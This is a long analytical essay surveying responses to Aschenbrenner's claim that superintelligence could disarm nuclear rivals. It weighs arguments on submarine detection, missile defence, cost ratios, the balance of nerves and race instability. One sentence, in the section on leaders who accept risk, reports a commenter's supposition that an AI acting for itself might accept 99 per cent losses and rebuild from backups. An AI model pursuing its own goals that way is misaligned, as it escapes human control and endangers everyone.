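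Aschenbrenner argues that arms control becomes unstable when disarmament reaches very low numbers or happens during rapid technological change, because a cheater could then start a crash programme and overpower everyone else. He thinks a world with no nuclear weapons would be unstable for this reason, and he also cites the Washington Naval Treaty and the arms limits after the First World War. He thinks an AI treaty would have the same weakness if a few months' lead were decisive.

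Strictly, this is consistent with the main text's claim that a state with superintelligence could probably defeat a large arsenal, although the two seem to conflict at first. The crash programme in the footnote builds more nuclear weapons of existing types, while the one in the main text builds new means of finding and disabling them. The exception for rapid technological change could also cover superintelligence.

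The footnote still fits poorly with the main text. According to the footnote, large arsenals are stable because an attacker who has to destroy thousands of weapons will almost certainly miss some. This argument is sound, and it still applies when the attacker has better technology. The technology has to be good enough to overcome the size of the arsenal, and the main text doesn't address how good that is.

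The exception also doesn't quite cover this case. As worded, it concerns states that disarm while technology is changing fast, but in Aschenbrenner's scenario the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. New technology would make those arsenals useless only if it could find and disable nearly all of the weapons, which is the preemption claim itself. The footnote therefore can't independently support that claim.

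China, the rival Aschenbrenner has in mind, falls between his two cases. It has well short of the thousands of weapons he calls stable, but far more than the handful that a treaty-breaker could quickly surpass. The footnote therefore doesn't settle whether the size of China's arsenal would protect it.

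## Commentators who find the claim plausible

Aschenbrenner gave almost no reasons for the nuclear steps of his argument, and several of his first reviewers in 2024 skipped those steps and argued about AI instead. Later writers have made more specific cases for the same kind of claim, on partly different grounds.

### The first reviews

None of the ten takeaways Axios picked from "Situational Awareness" concerns nuclear deterrents. The closest is the prediction that superintelligence will be the most important US defence project. Axios mainly doubted the technology, reporting that most experts did not expect AGI to develop from the language models of the time. Kannegieter, reviewing the essays in August 2024, also criticized the assumptions behind AGI by 2027.

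The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had got to know Aschenbrenner on OpenAI's Superalignment team, called the series "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read" in a blog post also titled *Situational Awareness*. He compared the arrival of advanced AI to the birth of nuclear weapons, "except more so", and could not imagine anyone in the US national security establishment reading the essays calmly. He praised the essays for seeing how much AI would matter, but he did not mention the preemption claim, and he wrote that he had no idea how the predictions would look in 2030.

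A reader of the post compared the essays to the old promise of nuclear power too cheap to meter. Aaronson replied that nuclear weapons did transform the military situation, and that the people who predicted this were right "however nutty they sounded at the time". That is a good reason not to dismiss the preemption claim for sounding outlandish, but it applies equally to outlandish forecasts that turn out wrong.

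The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz came closest to endorsing the claim. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he went through the Patel interview point by point, roughly accepting its forecasts of AI progress for the sake of argument. In response to the statement that a lead of a couple of years could be militarily decisive, he wrote, "If all this was really happening, a few years of edge is massive overkill." He added that nobody needs to know exactly how it would play out physically to know this. If anything, he found Aschenbrenner's timetable for what follows the automation of AI research rather slow.

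Mowshowitz's comment is about military advantage in general and doesn't single out nuclear forces. The reasoning behind it is respectable. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict a single move, so it would be unreasonable to demand the moves in advance. But some chess positions can't be won by any player, however strong. For example, a king and a bishop can't checkmate a lone king. A nuclear power needs only a few working weapons to avoid complete defeat, and Mowshowitz's argument, like Aschenbrenner's, doesn't show that a lead of a few years is enough to leave it without them.

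Mowshowitz thinks Aschenbrenner is "dangerously wrong and overly optimistic" about whether people could keep control of superintelligent systems, and he rejects the view that cooperation with China is bound to fail. He later wrote a full response, *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions*, and showed Aschenbrenner a draft. Their positions turned out to be much closer than Mowshowitz had realised, and they agreed most on cybersecurity.

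### Superweapons in two tiers

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that states will deter one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. One reason they expect states to go that far is that AI might produce "superweapons".

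They distinguish two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. A "strategic monopoly" would upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the leading state's mercy. The preemption claim is about a strategic monopoly, and they name five things that might bring one about or help to:

- a "transparent ocean", in which nuclear submarines can no longer hide
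- AI that pinpoints every mobile launcher
- a "fog of war machine", which produces elaborate deceptions so that a government can't tell what is happening or what its rival intends
- a missile defence that removes the adversary's ability to strike back
- weapons that nobody can foresee today

Four of the five are already in Aschenbrenner's nuclear paragraph. The fifth is large-scale deception, which he mentioned only briefly in the interview. Deception could help an attacker against launch on warning, because a government that doubts its own sensors may hesitate during the few minutes it has to respond. It could also backfire badly, because that government may instead assume the worst and launch.

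Hendrycks and colleagues place next-generation drones on the lower level, along with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. They think these could bring sweeping advantages "without nullifying an adversary's nuclear deterrent". Aschenbrenner, by contrast, relies on drones to disable nuclear forces, and hacking is his only early route to doing so. Hendrycks and colleagues give no reasons for the sorting, and the cyberweapon they describe attacks infrastructure rather than launch systems, so this is not quite a rebuttal. Still, these three authors take superintelligence as seriously as Aschenbrenner does, and they did not think it obvious that drones or hacking would defeat a nuclear deterrent.

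"Superintelligence Strategy" offers no more evidence than "Situational Awareness" does. Its list of possible superweapons is a single paragraph with no dates, probabilities or physical mechanisms, and nearly every claim in it is hedged with "could", "might" or "may". Like "Situational Awareness", it rests its general case on superintelligence speeding up all military innovation. It compares the sole owner of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, but the Aztecs, unlike a nuclear power, could not strike their attacker's homeland. The strategy it proposes doesn't require the superweapons to be feasible, only that governments fear they might be, and a government could reasonably fear a strategic monopoly that it thought fairly unlikely.

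### Six requirements for a disarming strike

The fullest case comes from Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation who previously worked on evaluating AI systems. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) does not mention Aschenbrenner, but it supplies much of the argument missing from his essays. It begins with six things that an attacker would have to achieve at the same time. Five are familiar: suppress launch on warning (with very fast weapons or by disrupting the warning system), sink every submarine, hit every mobile launcher, destroy every silo, and intercept whatever survives. The sixth is to overcome the nuclear taboo, the moral reluctance that has helped keep leaders from using nuclear weapons.

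Pimpale's main contribution is a reason to expect all six requirements to become easier to meet together. He argues that they have protected deterrents so far because meeting them at the necessary scale was too expensive, not because any was physically impossible. If AI made engineering very cheap, the cost of surveillance satellites, accurate missiles and interceptors would fall at the same time. If the requirements were independent, the length of the list would be a reason for doubt, since an attacker with an 80 per cent chance of meeting each one would meet all six only about a quarter of the time.

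He expects three of the six to become significantly easier. Large constellations of radar and laser satellites could expose submarines, and underwater drones could then follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors already in orbit could stop the missiles that survived a first strike. More accurate weapons could weaken the taboo on nuclear use, because a warhead that lands within metres of a silo can be small enough to produce little or no fallout. He thinks such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people, where a Cold War strike would have killed millions, and that governments have accepted that many deaths when starting wars before. This argument adds to Aschenbrenner's, which doesn't address whether a government would be willing to carry out the attack. But the taboo may not depend only on the number of dead. Some leaders might refuse to use any nuclear weapon, or fear the precedent.

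The weakest part of the argument is the claim that money was the only obstacle. This is plausible for interceptors and silos, but detecting submarines also depends on physics. A state that could build satellites at a tenth of today's price would still need a signal for them to detect. By Pimpale's own account, radar can pick up the surface wake of a moving submarine "in certain conditions", lasers need clear weather, and neither can follow a submarine continuously.

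### How much cheaper AI would have to make weapons

The economic argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for an extra weapon with what the other side pays to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender pays to stop them. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage. Pimpale uses these prices only as an illustration, but he predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by an order of magnitude. His prediction doesn't require progress in robotics, which makes it easier to believe than Aschenbrenner's robot factories.

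His evidence is that aerospace manufacturing is largely office work. In the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, he found that research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent was the cost of producing what they sold, which includes welders and materials but also more engineers. He also points to star trackers, devices that measure which way a satellite is facing. One can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand, because most of the price covers design and testing. He expects even bigger savings on military products, which require a lot of paperwork and staff with security clearances.

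These figures support a large saving but not, by themselves, a tenfold one. If AI did all the research, development and administration for free, the two companies would still have to pay their production costs, so their total spending would fall by a factor of about two to three. For a tenfold saving, production costs would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. That might happen if cheap design work lowered component prices throughout the supply chain, as Pimpale expects.

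Mass production also complicates the star-tracker example. Design costs make up most of a star tracker's price because manufacturers sell so few. A state that ordered interceptors by the tens of thousands would spread the design cost across many units with or without AI, and most of the remaining price would be for parts, assembly and launch. A rival without advanced AI could also lower its unit costs by building missiles or decoys in bulk.

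The ratio also depends on how many interceptors the defence needs for each missile. At Pimpale's illustrative prices of $1 million per missile and $100,000 per interceptor, the two sides spend the same amount if each missile requires ten interceptors. His longer essay, on his Substack, proposes about 100,000 interceptors in space, or nearly 190 for each of Russia's 530 or so long-range missiles. If the constellation had to grow in proportion to the Russian force, each extra missile would require the state building the interceptors to spend about $19 million. This suggests that a tenfold price advantage might not be enough, but it doesn't show that the defence would lose, because real missiles and interceptors both cost far more than these prices. A much richer state could also choose to pay anyway. At $100,000 each, 100,000 interceptors would cost $10 billion, which the United States could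 easily afford.

### Surprise attack or open build-up

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale thinks the most feasible attack is a strike "out of the blue" in peacetime. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, where they are as easy to hit as fixed targets. Most submarines are in port, and bombers are on their airfields. The hard parts would be finding the handful of submarines at sea and hitting everything else before the victim could respond. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, and he estimates that leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a counterstrike.

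This improves on Aschenbrenner's sketch, which treats mobile launchers as something the attacker must search for. Against an unsuspecting rival, most of the search would be unnecessary. But the attacker would depend on the rival staying at its peacetime level of alert. Pimpale writes that the scheme also needs missile defence to be viable, because even a good first strike would probably miss something. A state could hardly put 100,000 interceptors into orbit unnoticed. A rival that watched it happen could keep its launchers dispersed and more of its submarines at sea, which would leave the attacker with a much harder search.

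Pimpale weighs secrecy against openness. A covert programme would give the rival less time for countermeasures, and the attacker might disguise orbiting nuclear weapons, which the Outer Space Treaty forbids, as something like a space data centre. But espionage could expose the programme, and it would be useful only if the attacker started a nuclear war. An open programme might make the rival capitulate without a war, which is roughly the outcome Aschenbrenner hopes for. It would also prompt the rival to work on surviving an attack, and Pimpale concedes that the ability to retaliate "tends to be much easier to maintain than proactive defense". He argues that the side with better AI could respond to each countermeasure faster than the other side could invent the next. That may be right for design work. But he also points out that even infinitely capable AI would stop speeding up research once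 the project had to wait for people to run experiments, and the attacker's new satellites and interceptors would need a lot of testing.

Some historical evidence supports his view. For a brief period in the 1950s, he writes, the United States could probably have disarmed the Soviet Union, and a secret government study in 1983 found that the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos, under generous assumptions. So a large nuclear arsenal is not necessarily secure, and a technological lead has threatened deterrents before. The study gives limited support to the full claim, because silos are the only part of the force that an attacker doesn't have to find.

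Pimpale also raises the problem of allies, which Aschenbrenner ignores. If China attacked the United States, it might have to disarm Britain and France at the same time, because NATO treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. Pimpale is very unsure whether they would retaliate, but China would have to take the possibility seriously.

### What kind of AI, and when

| | Aschenbrenner | Hendrycks and colleagues | Pimpale |
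|---|---|---|---|
| AI required | Superintelligence | Advanced AI, up to superintelligence | AI that automates most programming and routine office work |
| Robot factories | Needed for interceptors in huge numbers | Not part of the argument | Helpful, not required |
| Drones | Find and sabotage the weapons | Fall short of defeating a deterrent | Follow submarines under water |
| Hacking | Perhaps decisive by itself | Falls short of defeating a deterrent | Confuses or delays the response |
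| Date | None given, from 2028 on his timetable | None | Mid-2030s |

Pimpale assumes an AI that is "not necessarily superintelligent". He pictures tireless digital coworkers of the sort that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have described, with human engineers still doing whatever the AI does badly. If he is right, the danger to deterrence doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, and someone who rejects most of Aschenbrenner's AI forecasts could still accept a version of the preemption claim. But Pimpale also has less excuse for leaving the details open. A superintelligence might invent something nobody has thought of, whereas his attacker has to succeed with satellites, drones and interceptors of kinds that engineers already understand, so critics can check whether those would work.

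He hedges more than his titles suggest. He calls the analysis qualitative, because much of the necessary information is secret, and gives no probability. He assesses whether a strike is technically feasible, without judging whether any government would order one. He also leaves open how much retaliation would count as failure, though he says it matters a great deal whether the attacker would tolerate losing "a city or two". Aschenbrenner sets a stricter standard of no significant casualties.

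Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to build the force once it had a sufficient lead in AI. If it gained that lead in 2035, the force would be ready between 2037 and 2040, well after Aschenbrenner's timetable implies. Pimpale put the American lead over China at about seven months when he wrote. He expects tighter secrecy and AI-assisted research to widen whatever gap exists, but says he is very uncertain which country will end up ahead.

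## Commentators who expect nuclear deterrence to survive

Several other writers take very powerful AI seriously and still expect nuclear deterrence to survive it, though none of them claims that preemption is impossible. Much of their argument is about how much of a rival's nuclear force a first strike would have to disable before a government would dare to order one, which Aschenbrenner hardly discusses.

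### Simple weapons and "godlike" AI

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, responded to Aschenbrenner in the Lawfare article *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025). They complain that discussions of military AGI usually ignore nuclear weapons, and credit him as one of the few people to address the question. They accept that a country with AGI could put tens of millions of artificial scientists to work on weapons and might win any conventional war. They write that he "could be right" about nuclear preemption but that they "remain unsure".

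These commentators doubt the claim partly because nuclear weapons are simple. The first ones contained no computing equipment, and a long-range missile can work with technology familiar to engineers of the 1950s. The weapons are not on any network, so nobody can hack them directly. The United States disperses its weapons and keeps their locations among its most closely guarded secrets. Seawater also limits what sensors can detect about a submarine.

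A weapon's simplicity protects it against hacking but against little else, since a drone could wreck a missile with 1950s electronics as easily as a modern one. The argument from simplicity is therefore a good reply to Aschenbrenner's idea of "remotely deactivating all the nukes" but a weak reply to what he says about drones and sensors. Goldstein and Salib also concede that launch orders travel through systems that an advanced AI might be able to hack.

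They also warn against two mistakes. They think the most common is to underrate how much AI could change, and the second most common is to assume an "arbitrarily powerful, even godlike" AI that can do anything. The second warning applies more to Aschenbrenner's unspecified new technologies than to his sensors and interceptors, which people can at least investigate. Because the warning doesn't specify where the limits of AI lie, it is a reason to be uncertain about the preemption claim but not to reject it.

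### Three ways to prevent retaliation

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, make a more detailed case. Lalwani previously worked on technology and national security at the White House. Their article *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), republished from the journal Foreign Affairs, responds to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, not to Aschenbrenner. In November 2025 they expanded on the article in a long interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that runs a podcast. They distinguish three ways AI might let a state escape retaliation: destroying the weapons, cutting the chain of command, and intercepting the missiles.

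These commentators think AI would clearly help an attacker find mobile launchers. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and AI is good at sorting through them. In most unclassified studies of such an attack, the attacker doesn't need a launcher's exact position, because it bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads. A smaller search area would therefore save warheads as well as time. But the attacker would still have to destroy hundreds of targets on land and at sea within minutes or hours, while the defender used nets, tunnels and decoys to hide them.

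Lalwani counts more than 150 separate systems in American nuclear command and control. Some command bunkers in the United States, Russia and China lie at least 700 metres down in solid rock, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy therefore considers a cyberattack the most plausible way to disrupt command and control. He thinks it might delay an order to retaliate, giving the attacker more time to hunt launchers and submarines, but would be unlikely to block the order permanently. The attacker would need lasting access to some of the best-protected networks in the world, and the victim might discover the intrusion and mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. Because of that risk, the attacker couldn't test its malware on the real network. It would have to test on a model, whose accuracy would depend on how much the attacker knew about a secret system.

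Goldstein and Salib find the simplicity of command systems reassuring. Winter-Levy and Lalwani differ slightly, warning that these systems may become easier to hack as states replace old analogue and wired equipment with digital equipment. Even a completely successful attack on them might not prevent retaliation, because British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order a counterattack if the country has been destroyed, and Russia has a semi-automatic system for a similar purpose.

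Missile defence has less than 30 minutes to detect, track and destroy missiles that travel at 20 times the speed of sound and can release decoys far cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy cautions against drawing conclusions from Israel, which is a small country and mostly faces short-range rockets. The point about range doesn't apply to Aschenbrenner's example, Iran's attack in April 2024, because those missiles came from much further away, but the point about size still does. Winter-Levy also mentions a figure of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles but certainly couldn't stop Russia's. Even with the tenfold saving that Pimpale expects from AI, protection against North Korea would cost $350 billion.

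### What a 95 per cent strike would leave

An attacker could fail by a small margin on all three routes and still do far better than any state could today. 80,000 Hours (2026), in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, its written summary of the interview, argues that this wouldn't help. Even a "95% effective" first strike would leave Russia or China with enough weapons to impose vast costs on the United States. (In the interview itself, Winter-Levy used 90 per cent as his example.)

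The table applies the 95 per cent figure to the arsenals of January 2026. The last two columns show how many surviving warheads would land on average if the victim fired them all, at two illustrative interception rates.

| Force attacked | Warheads left | Landing if defences stop half | Landing if defences stop 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1,796 deployed | 90 | 45 | 4 or 5 |
| China, all 620 in the stockpile | 31 | 15 or 16 | 1 or 2 |
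| China, about 34 deployed | about 2 | about 1 | about 0.1 |

For Russia, the argument is very strong. A single bomb killed tens of thousands of people in Hiroshima in 1945, and most of today's long-range warheads are many times more powerful. Ninety of them could devastate every large American city, and a nearly complete strike on Russia's forces could still leave about that many. If Russia's 11 operational missile submarines share its 704 submarine warheads equally, each carries about 64, so a strike that destroyed everything except one submarine would be 96 per cent effective. Winter-Levy says that a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, which would require ten on each of an American submarine's 20 missiles. Russian submarines carry far fewer today, but 64 is enough for his argument.

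The argument is weaker for China. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, so it could immediately fire only a few of those that survived a surprise attack. To use the rest, it would have to mount them on surviving missiles while the attack continued. Two warheads would still be a catastrophe, but Lalwani accepts that American defences would probably stop a lone missile. An attacker could therefore most plausibly hope to escape retaliation after a surprise strike that destroyed 95 per cent of China's nuclear forces. China could reduce this danger fairly cheaply by mounting more of its warheads on missiles.

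The behaviour of smaller nuclear powers suggests that a modest number of surviving weapons is enough to deter. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), an article in the Texas National Security Review, notes that Britain and France never tried to match Russia's arsenal. They built forces large enough to get through Moscow's missile defences after being attacked, and neither has more than a few hundred warheads. This is evidence that the two governments believed such forces would deter Russia, though they may have been wrong. The article also argues that retaliatory forces are becoming vulnerable, because sensors are spreading everywhere and computers can analyse the data.

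### The balance of nerves

Winter-Levy and Lalwani also question how much a state could gain from being far stronger than a nuclear rival. They follow the Cold War theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, who argued that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on what Winter-Levy calls the "balance of nerves". The side that cares more about the outcome, and will run a higher risk of nuclear war to get it, has the advantage even if it is much weaker. A government defending its own territory or survival will usually care more than one trying to extract a concession, which limits what the stronger side can demand.

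They point out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the United States and South Korea together are about 1,000 times richer than North Korea, yet Washington has had little success coercing either country on matters it considers vital. North Korea is a less convincing example than the ratio suggests, because it defied the United States for decades before its first nuclear test in 2006, with artillery in range of Seoul and China as an ally. Its nuclear weapons therefore can't fully explain its ability to resist.

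Winter-Levy also cites the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan. These defeats show that a huge technological advantage doesn't guarantee political control. But neither opponent had nuclear weapons, and the United States was fighting for limited aims. A state that could threaten to destroy a country without fear of retaliation would have a kind of power the United States never used in either war.

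The balance of nerves is also no evidence that a second-strike capability would survive, because it describes disputes in which both sides can still do each other terrible damage. As one side lost its weapons, the other would have less to fear and could act more boldly. The argument therefore matters most if AI leaves a rival with a damaged but usable force, and much less if AI can remove all of it.

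### The American nuclear monopoly

Winter-Levy argues that ethical and political norms might restrain a state with a decisive lead in AI, as they restrained the United States when it alone had nuclear weapons. He says the United States didn't use those weapons to dominate the Soviet Union because American leaders doubted the public would tolerate a preemptive nuclear attack, didn't want another war, and didn't want the world to see them as the aggressor.

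The American nuclear monopoly lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, and for most of that time the United States had few bombs to hold back. Declassified figures put its stockpile at nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The military kept none of them assembled and had to deliver them by propeller-driven bomber. Fifty bombs could have killed many people, but they probably wouldn't have defeated the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun much of Western Europe in reply. In June 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin despite the monopoly. The blockade fits the view that nuclear superiority doesn't easily produce obedience, but one would also expect it if the superiority was still small.

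The 1950s are a better test, because by then the United States had well over a thousand weapons. If Pimpale is right that for a brief period in that decade it could probably have disarmed the Soviet Union, it held back when a strike might have worked. But this example involves only one democratic government, and its leaders could not have been sure of success.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that new weapons arrived so gradually during the Cold War that neither side ever had a chance to fully overturn deterrence. It says the United States would have been "dearly tempted" to strike first if it had suddenly acquired a finished force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. On this reading, the Cold War never tested whether a country would hold back under the conditions that Aschenbrenner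 predicts.

I don't find either history decisive, and the precedent is weak evidence. It shows only that at least one government didn't treat nuclear superiority as a sufficient reason for war.

### Deception and doubt

According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Edward Geist, a scholar at the RAND Corporation, thinks AI may improve deception more than detection, and so help nuclear deterrence to hold. Hendrycks and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion, listing a "fog of war machine" among superweapons that might help an attacker.

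An article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, suggests that a defender could insert false images into an enemy's satellite feed, or send out underwater drones that change their signatures to imitate a missile submarine. The article predicts that AI will speed up the old contest between those who hide nuclear forces and those who look for them, without giving either side a permanent advantage, and says that a lead might be "both fleeting and hard to assess in real time".

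The second half of that phrase matters more for the preemption claim. A government might have the ability to disarm its rival for a few months and not know it, or wrongly believe it had that ability. More data might not help if some of it were fake. The possibility of fake data gives a specific reason for the doubt that Lalwani expects from any president told that an AI system has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. She points out that being certain of the locations would also require being certain of having seen through every deception.

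But the side with the better AI might also be better at recognising fakes, so Geist's argument is strongest for a rival that isn't far behind. A badly outmatched state would have to depend more on cheap physical decoys, which need no AI.

The rival would also have doubts. In 1949, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe that the Soviet Union had tested a nuclear weapon, even after American and British aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the test. The Modern War Institute article predicts no comparable signal when a state first deploys superintelligence, so a rival might miss the moment its forces became vulnerable, or panic over a breakthrough that hadn't happened. The article acknowledges that uncertainty could make a first strike less attractive but could also encourage arms races and more aggressive spying.

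### Leaders who accept some risk

One objection to the requirement of near-certainty is that leaders have often started wars without it. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview for 80,000 Hours, put a version of this to her guests. She said that an attack with five weapons is extremely different from one with 300, and that a leader who could probably destroy 295 of them might decide differently from one who faced all 300.

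Winter-Levy acknowledges that experts disagree about the value of being able to destroy most of an arsenal. Most academics, he says, think that the ability to destroy 90 per cent changes little, because the remaining 10 per cent would be devastating. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US government policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Winter-Levy doubts that leaders would take the risk, because he expects them to fear a nuclear war more than losing an AI race. They know what a nuclear war would look like, but can only guess what losing the race would mean.

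That is plausible for most governments most of the time. It would be less reassuring if a leader believed, as Aschenbrenner does, that losing the race would mean complete domination by a rival. Pimpale replies that missile defence could make an imperfect first strike tolerable, and the table above partly supports him, provided the defence stops 95 per cent of the missiles rather than half. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly considers it unlikely that strikes alone could disarm a rival, but plausible that a strike could destroy enough weapons for missile defence to deal with the rest.

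In the comments below the essay, its author adds that the size of the lead a state needs depends on what it values. A government that cares about its citizens would need to win with almost no losses, while an authoritarian government might accept heavier losses and so could act on a smaller lead. One commenter suggests that an AI acting for itself could accept the destruction of 99 per cent of its own side, because it could rebuild from backup copies. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument from unacceptable damage doesn't cover that case because it assumes human leaders.

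None of this supports Aschenbrenner's version of the claim, which is victory without significant casualties. A leader willing to lose two cities could act with a less complete ability to preempt rival nuclear forces, but that success could involve far more deaths than Aschenbrenner's version allows.

### Leaders who only threaten

A state might also get what it wants by threatening a strike it never has to carry out, as Aschenbrenner hopes. Goldstein and Salib agree that this could work if the rival really had been disarmed. They imagine the only remaining nuclear power demanding tribute or annexing large parts of the world.

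Winter-Levy and Lalwani's reasoning suggests that the leading state's threat would be much less effective if its rival might still have a few nuclear weapons. A government facing conquest could threaten to use them, and the leading state would have to decide whether to take the risk. The uncertainty that discourages a strike would therefore weaken the threat too. Supporters of damage limitation would reply that the threat can work without certainty, because a state that expects to lose fewer cities can threaten war more credibly. How much credibility it gains presumably depends on what it demands.

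*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how a state could avoid the problem by using its lead to win one smaller concession at a time, none of them worth a nuclear war. For example, it could build overwhelming conventional forces around Taiwan while AI-written propaganda persuaded China's elite that a war there was unwinnable. It could also sabotage a rival's industry and research in ways it could deny. This strategy is dangerous because leaders sometimes absorb great losses and sometimes react violently to a small provocation, so nobody knows in advance which demand would lead to nuclear war.

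Goldstein and Salib likewise accept that a surviving deterrent protects only some interests. American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans didn't care enough about the outcome to risk a nuclear exchange. They argue that if China won the AI race, the United States could probably still deter an invasion of its own territory, but could hardly threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea. A country could therefore lose most of its influence abroad with its nuclear forces intact, which would be a very serious defeat but not the one the preemption claim describes.

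### How long deterrence would hold

The forecasts that deterrence will survive all depend on how quickly AI improves. Winter-Levy compares the speed at which AI progress turns into military advantage with the speed at which threatened states adapt. He thinks a very fast leap in AI could open a dangerous window, especially if the advantage came from better analysis of data the leading state already collected. Rivals would notice new sensors throughout the ocean but might not notice new software. Lalwani says such a leap "could really change the calculus".

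*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* goes further and treats nuclear deterrents mainly as a way to buy time. A state with its own advanced AI could use that time to build better protection, but a state without it would eventually lose its independence even if it had nuclear weapons. According to the essay, the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, even though China has far fewer warheads than Russia, because China has an AI industry and can respond. The essay describes Russia as more exposed in the long run, since it has almost no capacity to compete in AI and might decline until it collapsed politically, as the Soviet Union did. It predicts that the smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm or to dominate economically.

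The Soviet comparison is only partly encouraging for a state that hopes to outlast its rival. The Soviet Union collapsed with its arsenal intact, but Russia inherited the weapons. Winter-Levy and Lalwani use Russia as their main example of a much poorer country that the United States still can't coerce.

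## Commentators who say the claim, if true, is a reason not to race

Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrents and concludes that the United States must build it first. Some critics accept the belief, at least for the sake of argument, but reject the conclusion. They argue that if one state is about to gain the power to disarm all its rivals, the rivals have a strong reason to attack before it succeeds.

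### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, develop this argument most fully. Their title refers to proposals for an AI programme modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb, such as the one a US congressional commission recommended in November 2024. They don't claim that superintelligence really would give anyone a decisive military advantage. They take that assumption from supporters of a race, including Aschenbrenner, and add another that the supporters also need: governments understand what superintelligence could do and care above all about their own survival. Then they ask what else follows:

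1. Nuclear powers are reluctant to attack each other because each could retaliate.
2. A state with superintelligence could disarm its rival, which would then have no protection.
3. A rival that understands this will see the project as a threat to its existence while the project is still under way.
4. Afterwards the rival could neither deter the leading state nor resist it, so it would have to attack before then.
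5. A limited attack on data centres and chip factories might therefore seem less dangerous than waiting. The rival could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons.

The last step is the least certain, because the rival would be attacking a state whose nuclear forces still worked. Katzke and Futerman accept that full-scale retaliation would be as bad for the rival as losing the race, but they think the rival might gamble on the war staying limited. They cite a war game about an AI race in which players who fell behind regularly went to war with the leader. The game is modest evidence, since its players risked nothing by attacking.

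They also assume that the rival must strike before superintelligence exists, which is an earlier deadline than Aschenbrenner's timetable implies. On his main route, the leading state would need about two more years after superintelligence arrives to build the sensors, drones and interceptors. The rival would be under less pressure to strike early, but the dangerous period would last longer, and satellites could presumably see much of the construction.

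The argument holds even if the preemption claim is false, provided the rival believes it. A Chinese government persuaded by "Situational Awareness" would have a motive to attack American data centres even if its submarines were perfectly safe. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the essays' national-security framing makes the dangerous world they describe more likely. Aschenbrenner expects China to take notice anyway once AI revenues and data centres have grown enormously. That seems right, but recognising that AI matters is very different from believing that it can disarm a nuclear power.

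Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have less reason to hurry. The United States might hide its progress, which they think unlikely given the electricity, construction and staff involved. Or the rival might expect to win, but that requires a race so close that either side could lose by slowing down for safety.

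This creates a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to lock down the AI laboratories. If the security fails, China can steal the research and the American lead disappears, but if it works, China falls behind and has more reason to attack. Both outcomes could be avoided if China were well behind but wrongly thought it could catch up, though no government could count on its rival making that mistake for years.

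### Whether states could trust each other to hold back

Aschenbrenner would reply that the race will happen whether or not it is wise, because each side will expect the other to run it. That would be true in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that states actually face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs. (Read in the usual order, their printed matrix swaps the 0 and the 2, which contradicts their description of the game, so the table follows the description.)

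| Payoff to a state that | if the rival holds back | if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| holds back | 10 | 0 |
| races | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that even quite unreliable verification could sustain an agreement.

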